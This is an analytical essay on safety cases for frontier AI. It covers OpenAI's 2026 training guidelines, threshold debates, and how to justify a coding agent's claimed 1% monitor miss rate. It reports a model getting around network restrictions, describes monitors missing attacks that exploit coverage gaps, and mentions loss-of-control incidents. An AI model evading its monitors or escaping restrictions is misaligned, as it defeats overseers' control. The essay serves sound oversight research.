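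In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. California sued the company in November. Its attorney general cited 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. By contrast, a British nuclear inspector can object to an unsupported number before anything has gone wrong.

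### OpenAI's safety-case guidelines

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

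IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several of which cover who can stop a training run and when. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the run, and each could veto it. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

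The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends "high recall" for monitors. Recall is the share of harmful actions that a monitor catches, so high recall means a low miss rate. One reviewer might consider 90% high while another might insist on 99.9%, a 100-fold difference in miss rate. The guidelines cover only training with reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

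In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks that full implementation would be a large improvement but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One objection is to the part on residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards, where thezvi worries that developers will list the risks they can think of and treat the list as complete. Thezvi also wants OpenAI to record an incident whenever a model attempts misconduct, even if a safeguard stops it. This would give the company near-miss records like those nuclear analysts use.

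By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes them as a new process and says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to release. OpenAI's monitors now cover all internal uses that involve tools. The company uses several layers of protection so that it depends less on any one of them, much as the American nuclear regulator does.

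Later that month, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. A monitor's miss rate could then help decide whether a company may build its next model. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one of the shared benchmarks. Perplexity is easy to measure and indicates how capable a model is, but it does not show how often a monitor would miss the model's harmful actions.

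### The dispute over thresholds

Buhl and colleagues take "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is unacceptable. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues want regulators to set probability thresholds, such as 0.1%, with lower thresholds for worse outcomes. They model these on a matrix from civil aviation that combines five levels of likelihood with five levels of severity.

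A threshold for total risk, unlike a limit on a claim, can make an unvalidated number less trustworthy. In the coding-agent example, the risk is 0.5% a year if the monitor catches nothing and 0.1% if it misses 20% of serious attempts. A company that needs a risk below 0.1% can get it by assuming a lower miss rate, and nobody has the data to contradict it. British nuclear regulators also use numerical targets for risk, but they limit some of the figures that operators may use to meet them.

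Clymer and colleagues propose two other checks that would help. Regulators would review the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Auditors would keep investigating after approval and revoke the approval if new evidence invalidated the safety case.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines the safety frameworks of five AI companies from 2023 to 2025. It appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though the three speak only for themselves. They found that no framework stated an acceptable level of residual risk, provided for estimating probabilities, or adequately allowed for false negatives in its own assessments. To show how the companies overstate what they know, Collman and colleagues added missing qualifications such as "we believe"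 and "we assess" to the companies' sentences. Some of these frameworks are now out of date, but OpenAI's current test, "sufficiently minimized", has the same weakness.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish a number "even if that number is itself a guess", and to revise it as they learn more. The purpose of publishing it is to let critics challenge it. Collman and colleagues expect honest numbers to show that companies should stop trying to build superintelligence, because they think disaster is the most likely result at the current level of understanding. A reader can reject that forecast and still agree that an explicit estimate is easier to examine.

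NASA's history supports stating a number even when it can't be validated. Feynman could compare the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 with launch records because they had stated it. If they had written only that the risk was "very low", he would have had less to refute. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine is a counterexample, since its maker, AECL, used its claim of a 100,000-fold safety improvement to dismiss a clinic's report of an overdose. But AECL had published no reasoning that the clinic could check. Stating a number helps critics only if its source is public too. This matters especially for a monitor's miss rate, because critics have nothing like launch records to compare it with.

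Buhl, Clymer and their co-authors justify safety cases partly on the grounds that other industries use them. Feakins and colleagues raise a different objection, that this justification fails if AI researchers adopt the name without the methods. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design, and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly use safety cases to judge whether a finished system is safe to release. Aircraft are safe because engineers reduced the danger at each stage of design, not merely because they survive test flights.

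This criticism applies to any miss rate that a company measures just before release. By then, the company has already decided what the agent may access and how much damage one action can do. Those decisions might reduce the risk more than a better monitor would, and the company can often verify them directly, for example by checking whether the agent has permission to delete a database.

Feakins and colleagues also object to two of Clymer and colleagues' proposals. They think that turning safety arguments into hard standards would defeat the purpose of safety cases, which let operators choose how to meet a goal. But British nuclear operators write flexible safety cases under numerical limits on certain claims, which suggests that the conflict is smaller than Feakins and colleagues think. They themselves include an acceptable level of risk in normal risk management.

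Their other objection is that Britain's Ministry of Defence and others have considered and rejected risk cases. But they add that those risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. Clymer and colleagues want a risk case written alongside the safety case to argue against it, so the rejection is only weak evidence against their proposal. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did something similar when they wrote arguments against relying on it.

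Both camps want developers to give reasons and to keep checking those reasons after release. They disagree mainly about whether a fixed number should decide the outcome. The American nuclear rules offer a reasonable compromise, because regulators can reject a proposal for exceeding a numerical limit but cannot approve one just for meeting it.

### The 1% miss rate

A reviewer could draw five conditions from these rules and proposals for accepting the coding-agent company's miss rate. The company should state what the number is based on, show how much the decision depends on it, let outsiders challenge it, limit how much it claims, and say what would make it withdraw the claim. No single rule contains all five in this form, and the limit on claims is the most disputed.

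The company would state the basis by writing that its monitor missed two of 200 planted cases, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.1% on the miss rate for such cases. It would add who wrote the cases, which versions of the agent and monitor it tested, and what share of the agent's actions the monitor reads. It would also admit that it has no data on serious attempts. OpenAI makes a similar admission in *How we measure alignment*, where it calls its own tests proxies. It found that models prone to reasoning about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Such tests may therefore be better for ranking systems than for estimating how often they fail. If the same is true of monitors, 200 planted cases could help a company choose between two monitors without showing that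 either misses 1% of serious attempts.

The company probably buys its agent's underlying model from a larger developer, which knows more about how the model behaves. In their work on understanding safety decisions, Barrett and colleagues found that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could include in their own safety cases. Frontier developers do not currently provide one.

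Barrett and colleagues also suggest asking whether a simplification is "true enough" for the decision at hand. With a target of 1 in 1,000 a year, the company's claim of 1% is true enough if the actual miss rate is below 20%. That limit assumes the company is right about the other two inputs, the chance of an attempt and the chance of grave harm after a miss. If both are twice as high as the company thinks, the limit falls to 5%. The company should report the 5% figure too, because a reviewer who doubts the other inputs will need it.

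The company could get an independent challenge by paying an outside team to argue that the miss rate is above 20%. The team could make its case without finding fault with the monitor's judgement, by showing that about a fifth of serious attempts would occur in places the monitor does not read. Collman and colleagues describe an extreme case in which defenders cover 99% of the possible routes but stop only 1% of attacks, because the attacking system is optimised to exploit gaps.

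The challengers also need access and the freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, including whether OpenAI could detect reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised. The terms are still stronger than those of many reviews, because readers can learn when something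 important is missing.

Nobody has set a limit on the miss rate that a company may claim for an AI monitor. The closest model is the rule for ordinary control systems in process plants, which would let the company assume that the monitor reduces the risk by a factor of ten at most. The miss rate in the safety case would then be 10%, and the risk would be

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 a year.

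The company would still meet its target, so it would not need the 1% claim. If the target were 1 in 10,000, the company would miss it under this limit and would have to reduce the risk another way, such as by restricting what the agent can delete. The factor of ten comes from refineries and no data supports it for monitors, but a regulator could set it before any company knew what figure it would need. Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. That body could propose such a limit, although its founders would benefit from a generous one.

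A safety case should also specify in advance what evidence would end its approval. Suppose the company tests the monitor on 100 new planted cases every month and suspends the agent if the monitor misses four or more. If the true miss rate on such cases is 1%, chance alone will trigger a suspension about once every four and a half years. If the rate has risen to 10%, the next test has a 99% chance of triggering one. The test can reveal that the monitor has deteriorated, but not that the planted cases were too easy from the start.

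The company needs a second trigger for that, based on real events. If the monitor misses 1% of serious attempts, the chance of a missed attempt in any year is only 1 in 2,000, but it is ten times as high if the true rate is 10%. Even one confirmed miss should therefore suspend the approval until someone has explained it. A new version of the agent or the monitor should also trigger a review, as should a fall in the share of actions the monitor reads.

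The company must be able to act on these triggers quickly. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around its network restrictions in September, as IT之家 reported. It has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Withdrawing a coding agent does not remove the code it has already written, which is why Barrett and colleagues list code in shipped products among the timing problems in their own example. The company should therefore record every change the agent makes, so that it can find and check those changes if it later withdraws the 1% claim.
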